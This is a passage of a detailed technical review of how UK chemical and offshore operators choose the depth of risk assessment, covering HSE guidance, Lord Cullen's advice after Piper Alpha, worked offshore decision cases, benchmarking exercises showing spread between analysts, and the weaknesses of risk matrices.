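HSE used to offer more specific guidance in two circulars, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (SPC/Permissioning/37) and *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (SPC/Permissioning/39). Together they gave inspectors the boundaries for screening societal risk and the range of proportion factors. HSE has since withdrawn both and moved them to the National Archives.

HSE's only stated reason for withdrawing circular 37 is its general policy of archiving circulars more than six years old. But age doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because HSE has not marked the lower-numbered circular on extent and severity, SPC/Permissioning/35, as withdrawn. HSE updated that circular's page in February 2024, and it still refers assessors to number 37 for more detailed guidance on ALARP.

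The withdrawal does not change the law, and HSE has not said the figures were wrong. An operator can still use them for a rough check, but would be unwise to tell an inspector that a score below 520 is conclusive, because HSE no longer presents that boundary as current guidance.

### A common guideline on harm to people

Companies and regulators are working through CDOIF, the forum that produced the environmental screening method, to try to agree on what a good assessment looks like. In September 2021 the forum began work on an equivalent guideline for harm to people.

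Neilson and Nicholls, from HSE and the consultancy RAS, explain that the lack of guidance had led some operators to use inappropriate methods. For example, some counted the valves and joints in their plant and applied leak rates from offshore installations, without checking that their own equipment would fail in the same ways. Operators also often treated *Reducing risks, protecting people* as guidance for industry, although HSE wrote it to explain how it regulates.

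The planned guideline has four stages:

| Stage | What the operator does | At the LPG depot |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Lists the equipment, reviews past accidents at similar plants and screens out minor events | Keeps the fireball and drops the weeping flange |
| Analysis | Works out how each accident could happen, what would prevent it, how far it would kill or seriously injure people, and how often | Models the fireball and estimates its frequency |
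| Assessment | Adds up the risk from all the accidents and compares it with HSE's criteria | Finds the total risk to the most exposed worker and resident |
| Further measures | Lists possible improvements and weighs their costs and benefits | Considers automatic controls for the sprays |

A matrix that considers one accident at a time can understate a person's total risk, and adding up the risks avoids this. Suppose a fitter at the depot faces five possible accidents, each with a 0.8 in a million chance of killing him in a year. Each risk is broadly acceptable, but the total of 4 in a million is in the middle band. Under the guideline, an assessment should give the highest total risk among the different jobs on site and among places outside it, for serious injury as well as death. It should also include an F-N curve covering all the accidents.

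Some operators wanted to divide the highest total by the number of shifts or teams, because each person is on site for only part of the time. With five teams, the fitter's risk would fall from 4 to 0.8 in a million and become broadly acceptable. Dividing is reasonable if the original figure assumed someone was always in the fitter's place, but if it already allowed for his working hours, dividing would count his time off twice. The working group agreed on how to handle such adjustments.

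The guideline would probably raise the minimum depth of assessment for some simple sites. It covers everything from bulk LPG storage to complex chemical processing, and its steps include estimating frequencies and adding them up. Under HSE's older guide, a site at the lowest level of proportionality may not need to put numbers on likelihood. However, under the guideline, modelling should be "proportionate" and operators can use generic failure rates, so a simple site might need only a short calculation. The guideline also can't remove the choice in the COMAH regulations between giving a probability and describing the conditions for an accident.

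How much changes will depend on how inspectors use the guideline. RAS wrote in the Chemical Industry Journal that the regulator will expect operators to meet it, but they will probably need time. RAS helped write the guideline and sells advice on complying with it, so it knows the contents well but has an interest in emphasising the work involved.

CDOIF planned to publish the guideline in 2026. ESR Technology, a consultancy that helped test drafts at COMAH sites, still calls it "forthcoming" on an undated page. It is unclear whether CDOIF had published it by December 2026.

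## How offshore safety cases set the depth of assessment

COMAH lets the operator of a chemical works describe how an accident could happen without putting a number on its likelihood. Offshore law was stricter at first, requiring the safety case for every operating installation to include some QRA from 1993 until 2006. Since then, offshore companies have also been able to choose the depth of their assessments, as long as they can justify the choice. The industry has developed a method for choosing, in which the depth depends on how familiar a problem is as well as how dangerous it is.

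### Lord Cullen's advice on QRA

Most of the people who died on Piper Alpha were in the accommodation block, where fumes asphyxiated them. In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*, Pape argued that many might have survived if they had been confident that the block would last a certain time and had protected routes out of it. Pape was HSE's head of offshore safety analysis in 1992, when HSE was drafting the first safety case regulations.

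Lord Cullen's inquiry heard evidence on QRA from companies, consultants, and British and Norwegian regulators. He concluded that QRA would be a valuable aid to decisions about offshore safety if companies used it properly. The risks were relatively high, many people lived as well as worked on the installations, and such expensive structures could bear the cost of the analysis. He also thought that offshore installations differed less from one another than onshore sites did.

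Offshore accidents can also spread in complicated ways. Piper Alpha began with a leak from a temporary flange. The leak caused an explosion that damaged the safety systems, and the fires that followed burst gas pipelines, which fed the blaze with several hundred kilograms of gas a second. By contrast, a single failure led directly to the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, an English chemical works. Equipment on a platform is packed closely together, both vertically and horizontally, so an analyst has to consider how each fire could start another.

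Lord Cullen specifically advised using QRA in only one case, the temporary refuge. The refuge is where people can gather during a major accident while they decide whether to fight it, wait or leave. It is usually the accommodation block or a strengthened part of it. He wanted each company to demonstrate by QRA that the refuge, the escape routes and the lifeboats would meet set standards in the accidents their designers had allowed for.

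Mansfield (1992), in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*, compared the planned offshore regime with the established onshore one from the risk assessor's point of view. Pape thought the nearest onshore equivalent of the offshore refuge was a protected control room, but a refuge has to hold everyone on the installation, and escape may be harder. Workers at a chemical works can often walk away from a fire, but those on a platform may have to stay close to it for an hour or more, so their survival depends on how long the walls, doors and ventilation systems protect them.

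### A numerical test for the refuge

Under HSE's 1992 draft guidance, the refuge had to protect people for a stated time of at least one hour, and the frequency of its failing within that time generally had to be below 1 in 1,000 a year. The refuge counted as failing if conditions inside became deadly before people had time to gather, assess the situation, decide what to do and, if necessary, leave.

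Here is the calculation for an imaginary platform:

| How the refuge could fail | Calculation | Failures per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| A fire is too severe for its design | | 2 |
| A lesser fire occurs and a ventilation intake fails to close | 100 fires × 0.03 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

The limit is 10 failures per 10,000 years, so this refuge passes. If the intake failed to close one time in ten, the total would rise to 12 and the refuge would fail, even though its walls were just as strong. HSE's offshore guidance page, *Fire, explosion and risk assessment*, lists later advice on testing the dampers that close such intakes, with the aim of making them almost 100% reliable.

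A company that passed the test still had to reduce the risk until it was ALARP and show that one hour was long enough for its own installation. Not every part of the refuge system had to last as long as the refuge itself. People would use the routes into the refuge early in the accident. The routes out to the lifeboats might have to be passable for only a few minutes, but those minutes could come late in the fire.

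HSE offered these figures as a starting point and expected companies to set their own in time. By 2006, its published principles for assessing safety cases no longer included the figures. In *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, HSE asks the company to set criteria for how long the refuge must keep working, then model accidents to show that it would meet them. The refuge can stop working if its supports collapse, if people inside can no longer breathe safely, or if they lose the communications they need to manage the emergency. HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges* describes the guidance as focusing on whether the refuge would last long enough for people to take corrective action or plan an evacuation.

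A company therefore still has to do calculations for the refuge, but mostly about consequences. It needs to know how fast smoke would get in, however often it expects fires.

### From compulsory QRA to a choice of methods

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required every safety case for an operating installation to describe the refuge, the routes to and from it, and the means of evacuation. The company also had to use quantitative risk assessment (QRA) to show that its measures against fire, explosion, smoke and toxic gas reduced the risk to people as far as was reasonably practicable.

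HSE's draft guidance recommended QRA wherever it was reasonably practicable, the same test the law applies to safety measures, but HSE did not want a full QRA of everything. Pape acknowledged that QRA was laborious, used scarce specialists, could delay urgent decisions and did not give very precise results. For some hazards, a company might calculate only the frequency of one event or the size of one fire. For others, it might do better to rely on proven engineering standards.

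*HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, 1995) reports that HSE had assessed about 250 safety cases by 1995. The three HSE assessors wrote about explosions because some of the methods companies used to analyse them made it difficult for HSE to decide whether to accept a case. HSE's doubts about offshore QRA grew later.

The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, which came into force on 6 April 2006, removed the specific requirements for QRA. HSE insisted that this did not lower the standard of demonstration. The company now had to decide which method suited each risk and explain why. HSE suggested that QRA might help with risks that depend on how a company repairs its plant or how often it carries out inspections, and that simpler methods might suit other risks better.

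The *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, in force since 19 July 2015, kept this freedom. Regulation 16 requires an assessment of likelihood and consequences but does not name a method. The European directive behind these regulations widened the subject by counting a major environmental incident as a major accident. A company may therefore need one depth of assessment for danger to its crew and another for oil spills.

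### Offshore Information Sheet 3/2006

*Guidance on risk assessment for offshore installations* (HSE Offshore Information Sheet 3/2006) explains how to choose between the methods. It is for the asset managers, safety managers and safety engineers who have to decide whether an assessment is "suitable and sufficient", the legal standard. HSE wrote the sheet with the 2005 regulations in mind but still lists it among its guidance on safety cases.

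The main rule is that the more complex the problem and the greater the risk, the more rigorous the assessment should be. The sheet presents qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative assessment as a progression, so a company can start with the simplest and go deeper only if that doesn't give the answer it needs.

The offshore rule explicitly includes complexity, unlike HSE's five factors for chemical sites. If a platform had a modest overall risk but a layout so complicated that nobody could tell by inspection which of two fire walls would save more lives, that complexity would be a reason to calculate the difference.

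*Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written by Oil & Gas UK, then the industry's trade association, gives a practical test, which is whether the assessment can distinguish between the options. A risk matrix is good enough for most everyday workplace risks, but it is too coarse to justify leaving out an expensive valve on a gas pipeline, where a QRA could show the difference the valve makes. A QRA would be little use for most workplace risks because there is not enough accurate data to distinguish one precaution from another.

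HSE's rule gives different results for three common kinds of installation. A large integrated platform has wells, processing equipment and living quarters on one structure. A fire can spread in many ways and reach a lot of people, so the company would normally need a QRA for the main fires and explosions and for the refuge. The company could still cover a dropped toolbox in a sentence or two.

A normally unattended installation is usually a small platform with a few wells and simple equipment, which a maintenance crew visits occasionally. The company can often use a semi-quantitative assessment, or even a qualitative one if the design is standard. However, low occupancy can make a dangerous platform look safe. If someone present all year would have a 1 in 500 chance of being killed, a technician who spends 18 days a year on the platform has an annual risk there of only about 1 in 10,000.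 HSE considers it more appropriate to use the risk for a full year of occupation, which in this example is twice the usual offshore limit of 1 in 1,000. The technician may also visit many such platforms, and HSE says the company may need to include the risk from helicopter flights.

The third kind is the mobile rig, which moves from well to well. HSE has encouraged owners of these rigs to use simple methods more.

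### Why simpler methods can suit mobile rigs

HSE's *Marine risk assessment* (2001) covers jack-ups (which stand on legs lowered to the seabed), semi-submersibles (which float on submerged hulls), heavy lift vessels and floating production systems. HSE wanted people in marine operations to use risk assessment more, especially qualitative and semi-quantitative methods. The guide includes worked examples of how to choose a method that is suitable and sufficient.

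Encouraging simple methods makes sense where the alternative is no structured assessment. If the owner of a semi-submersible is worried about flooding, naval architects can calculate whether the rig would stay upright with one compartment full of water, without knowing how often that happens. The crew and engineers can then work through how a compartment could flood and what they would do in each case. If they discover that both ballast control panels depend on the same electrical supply, they can start fixing a serious weakness. They would learn little more from a precise flooding frequency.

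A mobile rig can still have hazards that need a deeper assessment. A drilling rig may lose control of a well and release large amounts of oil and gas near its living quarters. It may also work beside a production platform, so an accident on one endangers people on both. The company might therefore assess the rig's stability in simple terms but calculate how a gas cloud would reach the neighbouring platform.

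### Grading by the kind of decision

HSE's rule applies to the assessment of an installation or a hazard. The industry also has a voluntary framework for individual decisions, such as whether to fit a particular valve. The offshore operators' association published the first version in 1999, and Oil & Gas UK replaced it in 2014. Oil & Gas UK intended the framework mainly for the harder decisions about major accident hazards.

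The framework has three types of decision, labelled A, B and C. A company looks at three things to see which type it is facing:

| | A: familiar | B: less certain | C: novel or contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Normal business, with well-defined good practice | New to the company or the area, or good practice allows several options | First use or unproven design, with no good practice for the whole activity |
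| Risk | Well understood | Some uncertainty, but established data and methods can deal with it | Very uncertain, with unproven data or methods, or experts who disagree |
| Outside interest | Little | Some objections or local media attention | Likely opposition from pressure groups or attention from national media |
| Main basis for the decision | Good practice | Engineering risk assessment | Precaution, informed by detailed risk assessment |

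"Engineering risk assessment" covers much more than QRA, including calculating structural strength, modelling fires, analysing system reliability and comparing costs with benefits. Every type of decision must meet good practice where it exists, and no decision may leave anyone at an intolerable risk. The types blend into one another, so a decision can fall between two.

The row on outside interest is the most debatable. Publicity does not make a leak more likely, and a company that followed this row alone could spend heavily on a small, well-publicised risk while neglecting a larger one. Oil & Gas UK argues that partners, regulators and the public take a keen interest in decisions that are complex, uncertain or important for safety, and that companies will normally take their views into account. It expects this to make the decision more rigorous or more cautious. The other requirements still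 apply, so a company cannot use a lack of publicity to justify a weaker standard.

### A familiar decision: servicing relief valves

Pressure relief valves stop equipment from bursting. Whether to fit them is a type A decision, because engineering codes already answer it. How often to service them is slightly harder to decide. A large platform has hundreds of these valves, and servicing one means taking it ashore. A valve failure could cause anything from a leaking air line to a large escape of oil or gas, and failure rates differ by a factor of almost 100 depending on the fluid.

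In one of Oil & Gas UK's cases, the industry code allowed servicing intervals from one to six years, depending on each valve's failure history. That range was too broad to set the interval for a particular valve. There was a more detailed published method, but applying it to hundreds of valves would have taken too much work.

The company developed a shorter calculation. For each valve, it found the longest servicing interval that kept the remaining risk below a limit. It set the limit so low that reducing the risk further would justify spending less than £100, so servicing the valve more often would clearly cost more than it was worth. Under HSE's 2006 principles, a company should be prepared to spend at least £6 million offshore per death prevented. At that rate, £100 corresponds to preventing about 0.000017 deaths.

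The company then adjusted the results by judgement. It shortened the interval for any valve with a poor record and did not lengthen it for any valve with no record. Overall risk fell because the company focused more of its effort on the valves that needed it. Oil & Gas UK puts this case on the border between types A and B. Good practice set the range, and the company used a fairly simple calculation to choose a point within it.

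### A less certain decision: a valve on the seabed

Another company planned to connect a new well to an existing platform through an 8-kilometre, 6-inch pipeline. It had to decide whether to fit a subsea isolation valve, which closes the pipeline on the seabed. If the riser (the part of the pipeline that climbs to the platform) broke, the valve would limit how much gas could feed a fire.

Some similar pipelines in the North Sea had these valves and others did not, so good practice did not settle whether to fit one. The tolerability limit did not settle it either, because the total individual risk without the valve would be about a third of the limit for workers. The platform's existing individual risk was 3 in 10,000 a year, and the new pipeline would add 0.4 in 10,000.

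The company therefore modelled the fire and found that the flames could at first reach the underside of the temporary refuge and the nearby lifeboats, so the valve might save lives. But the well was fairly close, and workers could also quickly shut the valves at the well, which reduced the benefit of the new valve. The company needed a QRA to estimate the remaining benefit. It combined past failure rates for risers with a cost-benefit analysis and concluded that fitting the valve was reasonably practicable. Because replacing a failed valve on the seabed would be expensive, the company also fitted a spare actuator, the device that opens and closes the valve.

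Oil & Gas UK does not give the figures for the cost-benefit analysis, but an illustrative version is easy to build. Suppose 200 workers share the extra risk, the pipeline lasts 20 years, and the valve would prevent half of the deaths:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths expected without the valve | 200 × 0.00004 × 20 | 0.16 |
| Deaths the valve would prevent | half of 0.16 | 0.08 |
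| Most the company must spend | 0.08 × £6 million | £480,000 |

The £6 million is HSE's older value of £1 million for preventing a death, multiplied by a proportion factor of 6. With UKOPA's more recent value of £2.5 million, the company would have to spend up to £1.2 million. HSE called a factor of 6 the minimum for offshore cost-benefit analysis, partly because one accident could kill many people. For onshore sites, its withdrawn advice allowed a factor as low as 1 or 2 near the bottom of the middle band.

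A deeper assessment is most useful for decisions like this one. The company had two realistic options, usable data on both, and a question that simpler methods had not answered.

### A very uncertain decision: the corroded caisson

A caisson is a large vertical pipe that hangs from a platform into the sea. The operator of a 20-year-old gas platform found that its caissons were corroding and might break loose. One hung directly above the pipeline that exported the platform's gas. If it fell and broke the pipeline, gas would engulf the whole platform, including the lit flare.

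A valve on the seabed could stop the flow, but nobody could test whether it would close. The gas cloud would last about a minute if the valve worked and more than an hour if it did not. Normally 76 people were on board, but the operator was about to bring in a floating hotel for maintenance workers, which would raise the number to 300.

The operator tried to calculate the risk using the lowest and highest reasonable value for each input. These were the figures if the seabed valve failed:

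| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Caisson failures per year | 0.0083 | 0.056 |
| Chance that the caisson hits the pipeline | 0.17 | 1 |
| Chance that the gas ignites | 0.1 | 1 |

Two of the platform's 12 caissons had already failed. The lower failure rate comes from spreading those failures over 20 years. The rate is nearly seven times higher if caissons can fail only once they are old and both failures are assigned to the last three years. The 17% chance of a hit came from a standard method for objects that fall from above the water and can enter it at any angle. This caisson was already in the water and pointing straight at the pipeline, so the operator used 100% as the upper value.

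Multiplying the figures in each column gives a fire about once in 7,000 years at one extreme and once in 18 years at the other, a factor of about 400. The operator assumed that such a fire would kill everyone on board. For someone who spends 40% of the year offshore, the additional risk of death would be between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 45 a year. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 900, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000.

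Oil & Gas UK describes the individual risk as highly likely to be intolerable. The operator took the precautionary approach and shut the platform down. A more detailed calculation would not have helped much, because the main unknown was the condition of the steel and nobody had inspected the parts that mattered.

To restart production, the operator planned to inspect the caisson, fit a restraint to catch it, check both often, and remove the caisson as soon as practicable. It also wanted to find out whether the seabed valve was closed. It assumed that the inspection and the restraint each had an independent 10% chance of failing, so together they would reduce the risk by a factor of 100. The highest estimate of a worker's additional risk would fall from 1 in 45 to about 1 in 4,500, which was low enough for normal operations. But with 300 people on board and the valve assumed broken, the risk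 of a mass accident was still high enough that company rules required a report to senior management.

The factor of 100 is somewhat uncertain because both measures could fail together if the inspectors missed corrosion at the point where the restraint was attached. But even this rough calculation helped the operator identify which facts to establish before letting more people on board.

### When more calculation adds little

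If the depth of assessment depended only on the size of the risk, the caisson would need the deepest possible QRA. The framework adds a second scale, for how well people understand the problem, and the two scales often support different approaches. A large, well-understood fire is worth calculating in detail, but a large hazard that nobody understands may first need an inspection, an experiment or a wider safety margin.

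Novelty makes this problem worse because there may be nothing to inspect yet. For the first platform to produce hydrogen at sea, an analyst could take leak rates from natural gas equipment, use them to model hundreds of accidents and calculate an individual risk to two decimal places. But if hydrogen equipment in salt air leaks ten times as often as those rates assume, the calculated risk could be too low by about a factor of ten. Modelling more accidents would not correct the error, because they would all use the same borrowed rates.

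The designers might do better to avoid having to estimate how often explosions will happen. Oil & Gas UK points out that this estimate is unnecessary if the plant can withstand the strongest possible explosion. If building to that standard is impracticable, a risk assessment can help decide how much protection to provide. For the hydrogen platform, the company could also test the equipment onshore and keep living quarters on a separate structure until it had some operating experience.

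Under the precautionary approach, the company replaces uncertain analysis with cautious assumptions, which makes it more likely to adopt a safety measure. It may have to adopt a measure whose cost looks grossly disproportionate, because it cannot show with enough confidence that leaving the measure out is safe. How cautious it should be depends on both the uncertainty and the danger. For example, a new kind of deck lighting might be very uncertain in some respects but does not call for a shutdown, because the danger is low.

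The framework limits precaution by excluding hypothetical hazards for which there is no evidence. This works well for the caisson, because two others had already fallen. It is harder to apply to a new technology, where a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has operated it for long. HSE's own test, which accepts a plausible account of how serious harm could happen, is more useful there.

Type C decisions call for precaution, but they still need detailed engineering risk assessment. The caisson calculation, for example, helped the operator justify an expensive shutdown. When two methods disagree, Oil & Gas UK tells companies to re-examine the data, the assumptions and the methods themselves, rather than weight and combine the results as the 1999 version of the guidance allowed. If serious uncertainty remains, companies should take a precautionary approach.

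HSE is particularly wary of companies that use QRA to justify leaving out a safety measure. If engineering judgement or good practice supports the measure, HSE wants a detailed explanation. It also suggests that very novel designs may need a proportion factor above 6. The higher factor compensates for uncertainty in the risk estimate by making the company spend more on safety.

### Acceptance offshore and assessment onshore

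Inspectors have to judge whether a company has chosen a suitable depth of assessment, both offshore and under COMAH. An offshore safety case should take account of each of 36 published principles as far as necessary for an adequate demonstration. HSE expects the safety case itself to contain the main argument and the important details, so a short summary that leaves essential parts to other reports is not enough.

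The biggest difference offshore is that the judgement ends in a formal acceptance. According to the minister's statement in Hansard (1990), the Cullen report recommended that new installations should not start up until the regulator had accepted their safety cases. Under the 1992 rules, acceptance meant that HSE was satisfied with the document's case for health and safety. Pape expected HSE to check the supporting references and perhaps visit the installation before deciding. He stressed that the company remained responsible for safety after acceptance.

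The owner of a finished platform loses money every week it stands idle waiting for HSE to accept its safety case, so the owner has a strong reason to do more analysis than it thinks necessary if that will avoid an argument with HSE. The operator of an existing chemical works can usually keep it running during such an argument. The need for acceptance therefore gives offshore inspectors more power to demand a deeper assessment, but it may also encourage companies to submit calculations that do not inform any decision.

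Acceptance also comes after the company has made many of its most important choices. The 1992 regulations required a safety case for the design of a fixed installation. The 2005 regulations replaced this with an earlier notification, which HSE comments on within three months but does not formally accept. HSE wanted to see the design while changes were still cheap. For example, a company can move the living quarters away from the gas compressors fairly easily on a drawing, but hardly at all once it has built the platform. A rough comparison of layouts during design may therefore be more useful than a precise QRA of the finished platform.

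Acceptance also cannot make up for a hazard that the company has missed. The platform with the corroded caisson already had a QRA, but it did not specifically cover a falling caisson. It put the risk to the most exposed workers at about 3 in 10,000 a year, well within the limit.

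## How reliable each depth is and what happens when it is misjudged

The QRA for the platform with the corroded caisson missed the platform's most urgent danger, although HSE's grading of risk assessments assumes that a deeper one gives a better answer. Researchers have tested that assumption by giving several teams the same plant to analyse, and by comparing computer models with measurements from real gas releases. They found that experts' full calculations of the same risk can differ by a factor of thousands.

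### The first ammonia exercise

In the first exercise, coordinated by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre between 1988 and 1990, eleven teams from several countries analysed the same ammonia plant. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the final results differed very widely, but that the exercise could not show the causes in enough detail. Pasman and Fabiano, in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*, call the spread an "Achilles heel" of risk analysis.

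One part of the exercise was designed to test the effect of depth directly. The consultancy Technica planned to analyse the plant twice with its own program, SAFETI, first quickly with the default settings, then with more carefully prepared data and a closer examination of any special hazards. A Dutch ministry was to repeat the quick analysis independently, so that the organisers could see whether changing the depth affected the results more than changing the team. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists the plan but no results.

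### ASSURANCE: seven teams and a factor of 25,000

A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and investigated causes much more thoroughly. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams, one of them from HSE, analysed an ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks holding 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and facilities for unloading ships and road tankers. The teams visited the site once and sent questions to its staff.

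Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen. The seventh counted how many independent failures it would take. These are some of the six teams' estimates, before and after they agreed on basic facts such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries:

| Failure | First estimates (per million years) | Highest ÷ lowest | Later estimates (per million years) | Highest ÷ lowest |
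|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 0.02 to 400 | 20,000 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 6 |
| The road tanker unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 0.15 to 3,700 | 25,000 | 0.15 to 2,100 | 14,000 |
| The ship unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 4.1 to 5,800 | 1,400 | 13 to 8,000 | 620 |
| A pressurised tank bursts | 0.5 to 13 | 26 | 0.4 to 13 | 33 |
| The refrigerated tank bursts | 0.01 to 1 | 100 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 50 |
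| A road tanker bursts | 0.0015 to 0.23 | 150 | 0.0015 to 4.7 | 3,100 |

Much of the first disagreement came from different assumptions about the plant rather than from the risk analysis. For the 10-inch pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, and others assumed it was always in use. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute such differences to the limited involvement of the plant's staff. Once all the teams used the same length and hours, the highest estimate was only six times the lowest.

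The other causes were harder to remove. The teams took failure rates from different databases, or chose different numbers from the same one. Only some included valves and flanges. They also disagreed about which causes of failure to count. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly a factor of 10 to 100.

The road tanker unloading arm was the main exception, and most of the spread in its estimates came from one team that had gone into more detail. As well as the arm breaking, this team considered the tanker moving off, a defective flange and a badly made connection. It found published data only for the arm breaking, so it had to guess the other three. These guesses dominated its estimate, which was about 350 times the next highest.

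Lauridsen and colleagues call that estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but it isn't necessarily the worst one. Ellis's study team at the sulphur dioxide works was worried about a driver setting off with the hose attached, an accident that a failure rate for broken arms would miss. The team that looked deeper had probably found a real cause of accidents but had no data to quantify it.

The spread in the estimated frequency of a road tanker bursting grew between the two rounds because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold. This may be a mistake, because the team's own failure rate for vessels, applied to the agreed 15 hours a year, gives about 0.01 per million years, not 4.7.

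The exercise also allows a rough comparison between depths. Two of the six teams took general failure rates from databases and made no allowance for the plant's own safety measures. The other four modelled the site in more detail, using fault trees, event trees or both. In the second round, the two simpler analyses gave the lowest figure for six of the 11 failures that all the teams studied, and the highest or joint highest for three. One of the more detailed analyses gave the highest figure for seven. The choice of method and analyst clearly affected the results, but nobody knew the true frequencies, so the exercise could not show that the detailed models were more accurate.

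An operator also cannot rely on a single team's estimate of how uncertain its figures are. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was significantly narrower than the spread between teams.

### How far the gas would travel

The teams also calculated how far from each accident the ammonia would still be concentrated enough to kill about 1% of people in half an hour. In light winds, this distance ranged from 570 metres to 3.8 kilometres for a burst pressurised tank. For a ship's tank spilling onto water, it ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because nobody knew how much ammonia would dissolve. The teams' assumptions about how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

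Part of the problem was that teams interpreted the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank failed but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculation, ahead of failure rates and gas models.

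When the teams combined frequencies and consequences, their estimates of the average distance to the line where individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. The largest area inside that line was therefore about 110 times the smallest. Their estimates agreed better for a risk of 1 in a million a year, ranging from 820 to 1,676 metres. For societal risk, their estimates of how many people would be affected by an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team.

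Even so, every team that calculated societal risk found that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit, which would have allowed 10. The organisers had made this finding easy to reach by inventing a far denser population near the plant than any European country would permit. At a real site close to the limit, the choice of consultant could decide whether the risk was judged tolerable.

### Agreement by prescription

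The Dutch have reduced such differences by standardising the method. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, from the Dutch public health and environment institute (RIVM), compared five sets of tools used in the Netherlands. The results were largely within a factor of ten of one another and were closest for events covered by the official manuals. The Netherlands later required analysts to use one version of one program with fixed settings.

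Pasman and Fabiano call this scientifically unsatisfactory, because everyone can now get the same answer without anyone knowing whether it is right. But a practical benefit is that a company can no longer improve its result by choosing a different program, and two companies applying to build near the same town get equal treatment.

Some evidence also suggests that a simpler method can match a full calculation. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that France may place frequencies in classes instead of calculating them exactly, and that it uses fixed thresholds for harm. Yet in RIVM and INERIS's *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot*, Dutch and French specialists applied their national methods to an imaginary depot and got quite similar risk results. This evidence is limited because the study covered only one depot, and fires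 are easier to model than drifting gas.

### Models against measurements

Accident frequencies are almost impossible to check. If a type of tank bursts once in 100,000 years, someone watching 1,000 of them would expect to wait a century for the first burst. Researchers can check gas dispersion models, however, by releasing gas in a field and measuring where it goes.

Gant (2025), in *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, reports an exercise in which 21 teams from Europe and North America tried to reproduce ammonia trials from the 1980s and 1990s. Their 27 sets of results came from methods ranging from reading a value off a chart to computational fluid dynamics, which divides the air into small cells and calculates the flow through each. At any given distance, the predicted peak concentrations spanned up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements.

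No class of model was better than the others. Some charts and some fluid dynamics models agreed closely with the measurements. Most models met the usual standards of accuracy when the team gave them appropriate inputs, but teams using the same model usually got different answers. So for this kind of release, a careful analyst with a chart could do as well as one with a far more expensive program. A chart would be less useful for a problem outside its range, such as gas flowing around the modules of an offshore platform.

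A program that performs well in a trial may not perform as well in a real assessment. *Exploring discrepancies between consequence analysis software* (Saturnino, Àgueda and colleagues, 2025) compared three widely used programs on one of the same ammonia trials and then on two accidents that Dutch risk assessments normally include. It scored each pair of programs from −1 to 1, where 0 is perfect agreement and a score above about 0.2 or below about −0.2 is a significant difference.

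In the trial, the programs ALOHA and PHAST differed by about 0.3, and ALOHA generally predicted less gas. For a tank that released 120 tonnes of ammonia in ten minutes in light winds, they differed by about 0.7, and ALOHA predicted more gas. An analyst therefore could not correct for the difference by always adding a margin to one program's results. However, Saturnino and colleagues studied only a few cases. They also ran PHAST with settings chosen to suit the trial but used its default settings for the other accidents, which may explain some of the change.

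### When a risk matrix gets the order wrong

A risk matrix avoids the appearance of precision, but it can rank risks in the wrong order. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

His simplest example has two rows and two columns. Probability and harm each run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below the line, medium if one is above it and high if both are. Here are two risks:

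| Risk | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

The second risk is more than twice as large but gets the lower rating. For both risks, probability and harm add up to 0.75. If that is true of every risk a company faces, every risk the matrix rates medium is smaller than every risk it rates low. The company would then do better to set its priorities by tossing a coin, and Cox called the matrix "worse than useless" in these circumstances.

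This happens when the more harmful risks are also the less likely ones, which is the usual pattern for major accidents. The matrix used earlier for the LPG depot has the same weakness, even though its bands have numerical limits:

| Accident | Frequency (per million years) | Deaths | Expected deaths (per million years) | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 12 | 1 | 12 | Upper middle |
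| Toxic cloud | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Lower middle |

The toxic cloud would cause over seven times as many deaths on average as the small fire, but a team that followed the matrix would put more effort into the fire.

Multiplying frequency by deaths ranks the two accidents correctly only if the team knows the cloud's frequency fairly well. At 0.1 per million years, the bottom of the same band, the cloud would cause 10 expected deaths and the fire would be slightly worse. Teams often use bands because they can't estimate frequency that precisely. Rushton's advice to choose the more pessimistic band when in doubt would help, since moving the cloud up one band puts both accidents at the same level.

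### Human error in overfilling studies

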